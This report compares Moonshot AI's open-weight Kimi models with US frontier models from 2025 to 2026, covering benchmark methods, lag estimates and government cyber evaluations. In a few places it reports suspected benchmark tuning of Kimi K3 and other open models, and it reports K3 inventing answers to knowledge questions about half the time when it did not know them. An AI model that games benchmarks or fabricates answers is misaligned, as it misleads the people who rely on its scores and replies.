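# Kimi models compared with the leading US AI models, 2025 to 2026

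## The Kimi models and how they are compared with US models

Kimi is a family of large language models from Moonshot AI, a startup in Beijing. The models write text and code, and they work as agents, running searches and operating other software for long stretches without human direction. Since July 2025, Moonshot has let anyone download the parameters (the numbers set during training) of its main Kimi models.

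OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the parameters of their best models. Those models have mostly set the frontier, which is the best score by any publicly available model at a given date. Comparing Kimi with them gives some idea of how close Chinese developers are to American ones, and of how much users give up by choosing a model they can run themselves. During 2026, careful observers estimated the gap at between two and ten months. Much of the difference between these estimates comes from the choice of measure.

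### The main releases

| Model | Launch | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 1 trillion | 32 billion |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 1 trillion | 32 billion |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 (weights 27 July) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
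| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 (weights 4 November) | 2.8 trillion | about 104 billion |

All six are mixture-of-experts models. Each contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a routing step picks a few of them for every token, the unit of text that models read and write (about three quarters of an English word). The total parameter count therefore indicates how much a model can store, and the active parameter count indicates how much computing each token takes. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts per token, according to its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. K2.6 uses eight of 384, according to the card of a derivative model, *Surge K2.7*.

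The first K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2*. K2 Thinking was a reasoning model, which means it wrote out a long chain of working before answering. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more of the later stage of training, in which the developer rewards a model for completing tasks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* mentions hundreds of task areas. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that K3.1 Pro's architecture is the same size as K3's.

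K3 and K3.1 Pro each have two release dates because Moonshot first offered each model through its own service and published the weights 11 or 12 days later. Anyone who measures the gap in days has to pick one.

### Open-weight and closed models

An open-weight model is one whose weights, or parameters, anyone can download and run. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Nathan Lambert (2026) distinguished this from open source, which also requires releasing the training data and code. The Kimi models are open-weight, as are most well-known "open" models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed sixteen notable releases and found none that included the data recipe required by the standard definition of open source.

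Open-weight models can still come with conditions. The K2 licence, quoted in Simon Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), requires commercial users above a threshold of 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2" in their product. K3's size is also a practical barrier, because its weights take up 1.56 terabytes and running it requires a data center.

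Claude, GPT and Gemini are closed models, which are available only through their makers' apps or programming interfaces. The maker can update, restrict or withdraw a closed model, and testers have to send every question to the maker's servers. Testers can use an open-weight model through another host, which helps keep secret questions from the developer. For example, the data behind Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models include runs of Kimi models on the American hosts Together and Fireworks. But a host may set the model up badly, which makes it score lower than it should.

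### Why a maker's own scores differ from independent ones

When a company launches a model, it publishes a table of the model's results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The footnotes to the K3 card show how two people can run the same model on the same benchmark and get quite different numbers.

Tools make a large difference to scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields, Claude Fable 5 scores 53.3% without tools and 63.0% with them, according to the card. On ZeroBench, a test of hard questions about images, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rises from 17% to 35% when it can use Python code. Agents also need a harness, the program that passes a model's commands to a computer and returns the results. For several coding tests, Moonshot ran K3 in its own harness, Kimi Code, and either ran rival models in other harnesses or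 copied their published scores.

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how long a model works before it answers. Artificial Analysis (2026), a testing firm, found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on its main index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost about ten times as much. If a table compares one company's model at full effort with another's at medium effort, the difference in scores reflects the settings as much as the models.

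Scores also depend on the number of attempts and the wording of the prompts. ZeroBench results count a question as solved if at least one of five tries succeeds, which gives a higher figure than the average of single tries. A maker can word prompts to suit its own model, whereas an outside tester normally gives every model the same ones.

Safety filters are a newer complication. When Moonshot ran Claude Fable 5 on SWE-Marathon, a long coding test, 35% of the tasks hit "fallbacks", where the service hands a request to a weaker model. Moonshot notes that this may have lowered the score. Any such reduction should count against Fable 5 if the reader is comparing the products on sale, but not if the reader is comparing the models themselves.

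Moonshot discloses all of this and takes many of the card's numbers from outside testers. But it still chooses which tests go into the table, and at least three of those tests are its own. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick results. To limit the effect, it adds results from its own test runs and from independent leaderboards.

### Composite indices

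Independent evidence comes from composite indices, head-to-head votes, government tests and single private benchmarks. Composite indices attract the most attention because they reduce many tests to one number.

The best known is Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a weighted average of test scores. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes version 5.0, which groups nine tests into four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each with a weight of 25%. A model that averaged 40, 60, 50 and 30 in the four categories would get 45. The tests mostly use English text, so skill in Chinese or with images has little effect on the score.

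A model's index score depends on which tests the index includes, and those change. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that in January 2026 the firm replaced three benchmarks that top models had nearly mastered with harder ones. GPT-5.2 scored 96.88% on one of the dropped tests, a mathematics competition, and 11.6% on one of the new ones, a set of unpublished physics problems called CritPt. A model's index score can therefore fall even if the model hasn't become worse at anything.

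Gaps between models move in the same way. Suppose two models score 93 and 91 on an old test that carries 10% of the index, so that the test contributes 0.2 points to the gap between them. If a test on which they score 60 and 30 replaces it, the new test contributes 3 points. Artificial Analysis (2026) made another change of this kind in September, removing a science test on which models had little room left to improve and giving more weight to private tests "to prevent gaming". Four of the nine tests in version 4.1.1, used in the summer of 2026, remain in version 5.0 in revised form and the other five are gone, so a score of 50 on one version is a different measurement from a score of 50 on the other.

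Artificial Analysis has commercial ties to the AI industry. The AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng is an investor. Artificial Analysis (2026) lists IBM and NVIDIA, which both publish open-weight models, among the launch partners for its cybersecurity index. Cognition, which sells an AI coding agent, created a test that makes up 15% of version 5.0. None of this shows that the scores are biased, and the firm publishes its test weights and methods, so outsiders can at least see what goes into the average.

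Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) tries to get around the problem of changing tests. It borrows from item response theory, the statistics that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty level. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch estimates all the Cs, Ds and αs together from the available scores. The models don't all need to have taken the same tests, as long as enough tests overlap. Epoch then sets the scale by giving GPT-5 a value of 150 and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet a value of 130.

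The slopes help to explain why the size of a gap varies from one benchmark to another. Epoch gives the example of two equally difficult tests, the puzzle test ARC-AGI and the programming test WeirdML. A model that rises from 140 to 150 on the ECI should go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. The same gain in capability therefore looks more than twice as large on ARC-AGI.

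The ECI also has weaknesses. Its values shift slightly whenever new results are added. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of a step on the scale depends on the statistical model's assumptions, much as it does with IQ. More important for Kimi, Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them harder for benchmarks. If so, the index understates the gap.

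### Votes, government tests and private benchmarks

A different approach is to ask which of two answers is better. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors type a question, see replies from two unnamed models and vote. The site then converts the votes into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. On the usual scale the chance that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is A's rating minus B's. Equal ratings mean even odds, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Artificial Analysis uses the same system for office work, with an AI model as the judge in place of the public. In January 2026 its ratings there were 1428 for GPT-5.2 and 1185 for GLM-4.7, then the leading open-weight model on the Intelligence Index, so that GPT-5.2 should win about four comparisons in five.

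An Elo rating measures which model tends to win, but not whether either answer was good. Public voters may also prefer a friendly tone to a correct answer they cannot check. Chatbot Arena began as a university project and is now a company that sells evaluations to model makers. The venture investor Tunguz has charted its ratings since 2023. In those charts, closed models started with a very large lead, open models were about even with them for nearly a year after the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 appeared in January 2025, and closed models moved ahead again in 2026.

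Governments also test AI models. The US does so through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, and Britain through the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both have their own staff and can use unpublished tests, which are hard for developers to train for. But CAISI belongs to a government that restricts chip sales to China and wants American models to win customers abroad. A finding that Chinese models trail would suit that government, which is a good reason to check it against results from testers elsewhere.

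The last kind of evidence is the single private benchmark, whose owner withholds the questions or the answers so that models can't be trained on them. If a model does well on public tests and poorly on private ones, its developer has probably trained it on the public questions or very similar material. Private tests are often small, though. FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition's coding test, has 132 tasks, and on a test of that size a score near 40% has a standard error of about four percentage points. Outsiders also have to trust the owner, who may have a stake in the result. Cognition is in the coding business, and OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's private mathematics test, and has access to much of it.

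### Points gap and lag

There are two common ways to measure how far behind a model is. The points gap is the difference between two models' scores on the same version of the same index. The lag is the time since a closed model first reached the score that an open-weight model has now.

Suppose, on a hypothetical index, that a closed model scores 50 on 1 March and a better one scores 53 on 1 June. On 1 July, a company publishes the weights of an open model that scores 50. The gap is 3 points, and the lag is 122 days, counted from 1 March, when the first closed model reached 50.

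If nobody releases anything in July, the points gap on 31 July is still 3, but the lag has grown to 152 days. A lag grows by a day each day until the next open release, so any figure for it needs a date. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) therefore gives two figures for K3.1 Pro, 64 days when the weights came out and 93 days by 3 December.

The lag can change abruptly because the frontier moves up in steps. If the open model had scored 51, the first closed model to match it would have been the one from 1 June, and the lag on 1 July would have been 30 days. One extra point, which is well within the noise of most tests, would have cut the lag by three months.

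The time lag that corresponds to a given points gap depends on how fast the frontier is moving. If closed models gain one point a month, a 3-point gap equals about three months. If they gain six points a month, it equals two weeks. A small points gap can therefore mean a long lag in a slow period, while a model can be many points but only weeks behind after a burst of progress. Epoch AI earlier estimated that open-weight models were three months and about 7 ECI points behind the frontier. For the period since January 2026, its figures are four months and 8 points. The lag therefore rose by roughly a third and the points gap by roughly a seventh, though the figures are too rounded for a precise comparison.

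The lag is also a backward-looking measure, of how long ago closed models reached the open model's current level. An open model may need more or less time than that to match today's best closed model. The lag is also counted from the date a closed model goes on sale, although the laboratory may have had a model that good for months before then.

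## 2025: Kimi K2 and K2 Thinking against GPT-5, Claude and Gemini

Moonshot released Kimi K2 on 11 July 2025. K2 was not a reasoning model, unlike the strongest closed models of that summer. People mostly compared it with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models on coding.

In its technical report, Moonshot AI compared K2 with Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all with reasoning switched off. K2 was strong on self-contained problems but well behind Claude on longer jobs. It led on LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming competition problems, with 53.7% to Sonnet 4's 48.5%. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix real bugs in open-source software, K2 solved 65.8% of the tasks in a single attempt, compared with 72.7% for Sonnet 4 and 54.6% for GPT-4.1. On PaperBench, where a model has to rebuild the code behind research papers, K2 scored 27.8% to Sonnet 4's 43.3%.

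Switching off reasoning made K2 compare better with the closed models. It beat all four on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with 49.5%, but models that used reasoning were scoring around 90% by then.

Outside evaluations placed K2 near the top but not first overall. On 17 July, after about 3,000 votes, it ranked fifth on Chatbot Arena and first among open-weight models. Epoch AI gives it 141 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and some five points below Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing K2 in July, thought it might be the best model available for creative writing, but also collected several complaints about invented facts. He warned against saying that a lab has "caught up" whenever its new model leads on something.

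### Lambert's argument that "DeepSeek moments" had become normal

Nathan Lambert read more into the release. A "DeepSeek moment" is a Chinese release strong enough to change Western expectations, as DeepSeek R1 was in January 2025. In Interconnects' *Kimi K2 and when "DeepSeek Moments" become normal*, an essay in his newsletter, Lambert called K2 another one and drew three conclusions:

- HighFlyer, the company that built DeepSeek, was far from being China's only capable AI developer.
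- China was still approaching the frontier, or had reached it.
- The West was falling further behind on open models.

His main evidence was how little extra training K2 had needed. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek trained V3, the model underneath R1, on 14.8 trillion. K2 has 32 billion active parameters and V3 has 37 billion. A common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

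which gives about 3.0 × 10^24 operations for K2 and 3.3 × 10^24 for V3. Moonshot had apparently trained a clearly better model with slightly less computing. Lambert inferred that restrictions on chip exports would slow Chinese companies down but could not stop them from training good models.

That inference seems right, but it doesn't mean that computing power had stopped mattering. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10^25 operations, roughly 16 times its estimate for K2 Thinking, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative.

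The conclusion about DeepSeek has held up best. In Epoch AI's data from the end of 2025, three Chinese companies were practically level, with ECI scores of 145.3 for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking, 145.1 for K2 Thinking and 144.6 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The claim about reaching the frontier looks weaker, because in the same data every frontier model since 2023 is American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

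In July, Lambert named Meta's Llama 4 Maverick as "maybe" the best American open model. The United States briefly regained the lead in open models in August, when OpenAI released the much stronger gpt-oss-120b, but lost it to K2 Thinking in November.

Lambert expected K2 to cause less of a stir than R1 for two reasons. R1 was the first model to show users its reasoning, which made it popular far outside the technical community. The public had also already heard from DeepSeek's figure of about $5 million for V3 that a final training run could be cheap, so another low figure would surprise fewer people. CNBC later reported a figure of $4.6 million for K2 Thinking, which *Top Agentic Results, Open Weights* repeats.

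A month after its release, K2 Thinking had only 10% as many downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same age, and less than 5% as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss, according to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But downloads are a poor measure of use for a model this large. K2 Thinking takes up about 594 gigabytes, so most people who tried it would have used a hosted copy. Within days of its release, the original K2 had passed Grok 4 in usage on OpenRouter, which routes requests to many models.

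In November, Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *5 Thoughts on Kimi K2 Thinking* that DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi "all have seasons of their best releases", and he expected companies such as Z.ai and Meituan to join them. Some of these companies had started building foundation models only after R1 and had needed about six months to get near the best open models.

Pressed for a number, Lambert estimated the gap between the best closed and open models at "4-6+ months". He thought it looked smaller to the public because Chinese labs release models faster, while Anthropic sometimes takes months to release a finished model. He also thought Chinese labs did well on key benchmarks before they did well in everyday use, because they did not yet have feedback on many common uses. In his view, Qwen had already made that transition.

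### K2 Thinking's scores

K2 Thinking, released on 6 November 2025, was the reasoning version of K2. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2-Thinking* (2025) reports that it scored 67 on the Intelligence Index, the highest score of any open-weight model until then. Among the makers of closed models, only OpenAI scored higher, with 68 for GPT-5. The next-highest open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2, scored 61.

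OpenAI had released GPT-5 on 7 August, so on this index the lag was 91 days.

K2 Thinking ranked above Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index but scored lower on the ECI, at 145.1 against 146.2. The uncertainty ranges overlap (142.8 to 147.0 for K2 Thinking, 144.2 to 149.2 for Gemini), so the fairest reading of the ECI scores is a tie. But o3 had already passed K2 Thinking's ECI score on 16 April, 204 days before K2 Thinking's release. This put K2 Thinking nearly seven months behind on the ECI, compared with three months on the Artificial Analysis index.

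Moonshot's own figures were the ones most people saw first. FriendliAI, a company that hosts models, reproduces the full table, from which these rows come:

| Test (scores in %) | K2 Thinking | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 44.9 | 41.7 | 32.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 23.9 | 26.3 | 19.8 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 60.2 | 54.9 | 24.1 |
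| SWE-bench Verified | 71.3 | 74.9 | 77.2 |
| Terminal-Bench (work at a command line) | 47.1 | 43.8 | 51.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 83.1 | 87.0 | 64.0 |

K2 Thinking's score of 44.9% on Humanity's Last Exam made headlines. According to the footnotes of Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model could take up to 120 steps per question, searching the web and running code, with up to 48,000 reasoning tokens per step. Moonshot blocked access to Hugging Face during the test because the model might find answers there. Without the block, K2 Thinking scored 51.3%, which suggests the precaution was needed.

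Moonshot also produced the GPT-5 and Claude figures in that row, but it doesn't seem to have been trying to make its rivals look bad. Its 41.7% for GPT-5 is higher than the 35.2% that OpenAI had published, though OpenAI's figure includes questions with images and Moonshot's does not. For Grok 4, Moonshot had measured 38.6% on the text questions but printed the higher 41.0% from Grok's own launch.

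The lead did depend on the tools. Without them, Artificial Analysis measured 22.3% for K2 Thinking, against 26.5% for GPT-5.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat K2 Thinking on all four of Moonshot's coding tests that involve working with tools, such as SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. K2 Thinking won the three that only involve writing a program, one of them by just 0.1 points. The original K2 had shown much the same pattern against Sonnet 4. Artificial Analysis also ranked K2 Thinking higher on writing programs (second on LiveCodeBench) than on working with tools (sixth on Terminal-Bench Hard).

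The exception was τ²-Bench Telecom, in which a model acts as a customer service agent using a phone company's software. K2 Thinking scored 93%, the highest result Artificial Analysis had measured, while the runners-up scored 87%. In a review also called *Kimi K2 Thinking*, Mowshowitz advised readers not to get carried away, because comparisons of open and closed models usually feature the open model's best benchmark. Mowshowitz was most struck by how few people were talking about a model with such good scores. One user found it "obviously worse" than GPT-5 outside mathematics and coding, though by a fairly modest margin.

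### The cost of a wordy model

K2 Thinking generated 140 million tokens completing the Intelligence Index tests, more than any model before it. GPT-5 used about half as many and DeepSeek-V3.2 about 40% as many. The index score doesn't reflect token use, so two models can both score 67 even if one generates twice as many tokens as the other.

Because users pay for each token, K2 Thinking's long outputs offset much of its price advantage over GPT-5. Moonshot charged $2.50 per million output tokens, so the 140 million that K2 Thinking used cost $350, nearly all of the $356 that Artificial Analysis reported for the full run. GPT-5's output tokens cost four times as much, at $10 per million, but its full run cost only about two and a half times as much, at $913. DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored ten points lower than K2 Thinking, cost $41 to run.

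K2 Thinking was also slow. Moonshot's standard service produced about eight tokens per second, so a 10,000-token answer took 21 minutes. Its "turbo" service produced about 50 tokens per second, which cut the time to a little over three minutes, but it charged $8 per million output tokens. At that price, the full run cost $1,172, more than GPT-5's. Other hosts were just starting to offer the model in November 2025.

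### The US government's evaluation

CAISI tested K2 Thinking in the same month and published its results in December. It found that K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released, but "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1 from August. On software and hacking tasks, K2 Thinking was behind GPT-5 and even Claude Opus 4, released in May.

| Test (scores in %) | Task | K2 Thinking | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | DeepSeek V3.1 |
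|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | exploiting known software flaws | 50.5 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 36.7 |
| Cybench | hacking exercises | 40.0 | 73.5 | 46.9 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing real bugs | 56.2 | 63.0 | 66.7 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | questions from many subjects | 89.3 | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU | the same in many languages | 83.2 | 87.7 | 83.8 | 82.2 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 83.8 | 86.9 | 78.8 | 79.3 |
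| SMT 2025 | mathematics competition | 93.1 | 91.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | mathematics competition | 84.3 | 91.9 | 66.7 | 77.6 |

Most of K2 Thinking's improvement over V3.1 can fairly be called "modest". It did not improve on Cybench and gained only 1.4 points on SWE-bench Verified. Its gains were more than modest on each mathematics test, at about seven points, and on CVE-Bench, at nearly 14. Epoch AI also found a larger improvement, with V3.1 scoring 138.5 on the ECI, 6.5 points below K2 Thinking.

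CAISI's evaluation of K2 Thinking doesn't look slanted, although the US government had a clear interest in such findings. In September, NIST published CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek's models with a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that "American AI dominates". But CAISI gave K2 Thinking 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, above the 84.6% that Moonshot had reported. It also credited the model with advancing the open-weight frontier, which its scores support, since K2 Thinking beat OpenAI's gpt-oss on seven of the eight tests.

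CAISI also tested for censorship by asking politically sensitive questions and checking the answers for the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. The answers echoed about 26% of those talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. None of the capability indices measures this, but it matters to anyone who wants to use the model in Chinese.

### Why the two rankings differ

Artificial Analysis scored K2 Thinking one point below GPT-5. That is compatible with CAISI's finding that it trailed a six-month-old Claude model on some of the most practical tasks.

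Much of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. The Intelligence Index then consisted of ten tests. Only two had the model work as an agent, including τ²-Bench Telecom, where K2 Thinking did best, and none covered hacking. CAISI used eight tests, of which three were agentic, and two of those three covered hacking.

CAISI's own numbers show how much the weights matter. On the three agentic tests, K2 Thinking averages 48.9% and GPT-5 67.4%, a gap of 18.5 points. On the five tests of knowledge and mathematics the averages are 86.7% and 89.6%, a gap of 2.9 points. If the agentic tests carry a share w of the total weight, the overall gap is

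gap = 18.5w + 2.9(1 − w)

K2 Thinking is 6 points behind if agentic tests make up a fifth of the weight, and more than 15 behind if they make up four-fifths. In the comparison with Opus 4, the weighting can even change which model leads. Opus 4 is 11.2 points ahead on the agentic tests and 6.4 behind on the others, so it leads overall only if agentic tests make up more than about 36% of the weight.

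The models differ little on knowledge tests. CAISI's MMLU-Pro scores for seven models, from the original DeepSeek R1 to GPT-5, all fell between 85.5% and 90.2%, while the same models' Cybench scores ranged from 16.7% to 73.5%. An average based mostly on tests like MMLU-Pro will show almost any two good models as close, even if one is much worse at long tasks.

The test setup accounts for some of the rest. K2 Thinking scored 71.3% on SWE-bench Verified when Moonshot ran it, using its own harness and a system prompt rewritten for the task, but 56.2% when CAISI did. CAISI noted in May 2026 that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', and attributed this to differences in prompts, harness and token budget. GPT-5's score was also lower, at 63.0% in CAISI's test compared with the 74.9% OpenAI reported, but K2 Thinking's gap to GPT-5 still grew from 3.6 points to 6.8. A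 token limit could lower the score of an unusually wordy model like K2 Thinking more, although CAISI doesn't say whether the model reached the limit.

Vals AI, another independent tester, used different settings from Moonshot's. Its *Kimi K2 Thinking* lists a cap of 32,000 output tokens and a temperature of 0.6. Temperature controls how random the output is, and Moonshot recommends 1.0. Moonshot also allowed at least 96,000 reasoning tokens on most of its own tests without tools. Vals AI ranked the model eighth of 41 on questions about case law and 30th of 37 on SWE-bench. The rankings include models from 2026, so the model's age partly explains its low place on SWE-bench, but age doesn't easily explain the gap between the two tests.

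For someone choosing a model in late 2025, CAISI's result was the better guide to software and security work, while the Intelligence Index was more useful for question answering and simple tool use. Neither supported the claim that Kimi had matched GPT-5 in all areas.

K2 Thinking's second place didn't last long. Google released Gemini 3 Pro twelve days later, and Epoch AI scored it at 154.0, almost nine points higher. The models of 2026 have since overtaken all of these 2025 results. In CAISI's tests of spring 2026, GPT-5.5 solved 81% of SWE-bench Verified and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 74%, both well above anything CAISI had recorded in 2025. The old index scores can't be compared with the new ones because the index has become harder. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Kimi K3 a score of 57 on a later version, although it is a far stronger model than K2 Thinking, which had scored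 67 on the earlier one.

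## January to September 2026: Kimi K2.5 to K3 and the claim of a shrinking gap

Moonshot released two more versions of K2 in early 2026. Each was the leading open-weight model at launch, a few points behind the best American models. The first, K2.5, was released on 27 January and ranked behind only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Artificial Analysis gives it 47 on the Intelligence Index. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports scores of 51 for GPT-5.2, 49 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 48 for Gemini 3 Pro.

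K2.6 followed on 20 April with a score of 54. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026) placed it fourth, behind Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose best models all scored 57. By 30 April GPT-5.5 had scored 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), so Kimi's gap had doubled from three points to six in ten days.

Lambert (2026) had argued in February, in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, that this was normal. Every four to six months, a new open-weight model prompts claims that the gap has never been smaller, and Lambert, who has built open models himself, found those claims overblown each time. He estimated the gap at about six months and thought a steady lag of six to nine months was by far the most likely future.

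Lambert also suspected that the Intelligence Index overrated open models, because an average can hide one terrible result and developers can tune models to public tests. He made an exception for coding, where public code and automatic checking give every lab plenty to train on.

He was still surprised that open models had kept up at all, given how much more the American labs could spend. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as Moonshot's Chinese rivals MiniMax and Zhipu (which makes the GLM models) combined.

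### K3's scores at launch

Kimi K3, launched on 16 July, has almost three times as many parameters as K2.6. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it a score of 57 on its index, 13 points more than K2.6. K2.6 must therefore have scored 44 on the version of the index then in use, ten points below its April score. This makes K3's 57 a much better result than the 57 that the leading models scored in April.

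| Measure | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 57 | 60 | 59 | 56 |
| Average cost per index task | $0.94 | $2.75 | $1.04 | $1.80 |
| GDPval-AA v2, office tasks (Elo) | 1668 | 1760 | 1748 | 1600 |
| AA-Briefcase, long office tasks (Elo) | 1543 | 1574 | 1501 | 1347 |

Fable 5 had led the index since 9 June, at first by four points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). It was the first closed model to reach K3's score of 57, so on this index K3 was 37 days behind at launch and 48 days behind when its weights came out. If K3 had scored 56, the lag would have been longer, because it would have been measured from the release of Opus 4.8, an earlier model.

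K3's best results came on office work. AA-Briefcase is a private test in which a model works through large collections of files to produce spreadsheets, presentations and mock-ups. K3's rating of 1543 implies that it would win about 46% of direct comparisons with Fable 5. It was almost level with Fable 5 on quality of analysis but well behind GPT-5.6 Sol on presentation.

K3 was slow on AA-Briefcase, though. Artificial Analysis measured an average of 56.4 minutes per task, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5. K3 took 83 turns per task, compared with 67 for Fable 5 and 50 for Sol. At $10.57 per task, it also cost more than Opus 4.8, even though it cost about half as much as Opus 4.8 on the shorter tasks of the main index.

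Kimi's price per token again makes it look cheaper than it is. K3's output tokens cost $15 per million, half of Sol's $30, but K3 cost only 10% less per index task on average. It also cost about three times as much per task as GLM-5.2, another open-weight model.

K3's results on factual knowledge were mixed. It answered 46% of Artificial Analysis' knowledge questions correctly, up from 33% for K2.6. But when it did not know the answer, it made one up 51% of the time, compared with 39% for K2.6. Overall, it answered about 28% of all the questions incorrectly, close to K2.6's 26%.

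Other rankings were at least as favourable. Vals AI placed K3 second overall, and K3 came first in the Frontend Code Arena, where developers vote on web design work. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* gives its preliminary rating there as 1,679 and reports that it led in six of seven categories. This ranking greatly helped K3's reputation, but web design is a narrow skill in which appearance matters a great deal. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned on launch day that early benchmarks and viral demonstrations might overstate the model's reliability.

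Moonshot's own announcement, quoted in MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, admitted to "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and Sol. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark saw signs that Moonshot had tuned K3 to the benchmarks at the expense of broader ability. Clark has a stake in the comparison as a co-founder of Anthropic, but people without one reported something similar. Florian Brand, who works at the AI company Prime Intellect and paid for Moonshot's $200 plan, found K3's code simpler and easier to read than that of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI's coding tool then found unusual cases that K3 had missed. In Lambert and Brand's *Open models recap*, Brand put K3 at the level of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 for this kind of work.

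### The joint British and American cyber assessment

K3's least favorable results came on 23 July, four days before its weights were due to be released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 far behind the best American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks.

On ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 tasks, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading US models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 took none of the tasks to the highest level of severity, while the best US models did so on 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the whole sequence in one of its ten attempts, while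 the two most reliable US models had completed it six and seven times.

A difference of 20 tasks to none is too large to attribute to chance, but the assessment was small because the institutes could run only a few tests, given how Moonshot hosted the model. Their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability is based on ExploitBench alone, whereas the estimates for other models use more tasks from more areas. The simulated network also had no defenders.

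The institutes switched off the safeguards on the US models, which normally refuse many such requests. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks. Switching off the US safeguards was the right choice for measuring the technical gap, because the comparison then shows what the models can do. An ordinary customer of Anthropic or OpenAI would not get the same help.

### Lambert's revised estimate

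Lambert had already changed his mind by then. Within days of the launch, he wrote in Interconnects that K3 had cut the gap from "the debated 6-9 months" to "say 3-5 months". He called it the closest an open model had come to the frontier since DeepSeek R1.

Much of his evidence was K3's place on the Intelligence Index, the Vals AI index and the Frontend Code Arena. In February he had warned against reading too much into rankings like these. His other reasons had more to do with how Moonshot had built the model:

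- DeepSeek got close with R1 because it was unusually quick to switch to reasoning models. Moonshot got close by improving everything at once, including data, algorithms, architecture and training tasks, which is the same work that OpenAI and Anthropic do.
- Moonshot reports that its changes to K3's design and training made its use of computing power about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's.
- Chinese labs have fewer customers to serve, so they can spend more of their computing power on training.
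- Catching up costs less than inventing the next method.

In the podcast with Brand, Lambert also said that Chinese labs' access to chips obtained by getting around export controls had "massively increased" over the previous six to nine months. That slightly weakens the case that efficiency explains the labs' progress, since the extra chips would explain some of it.

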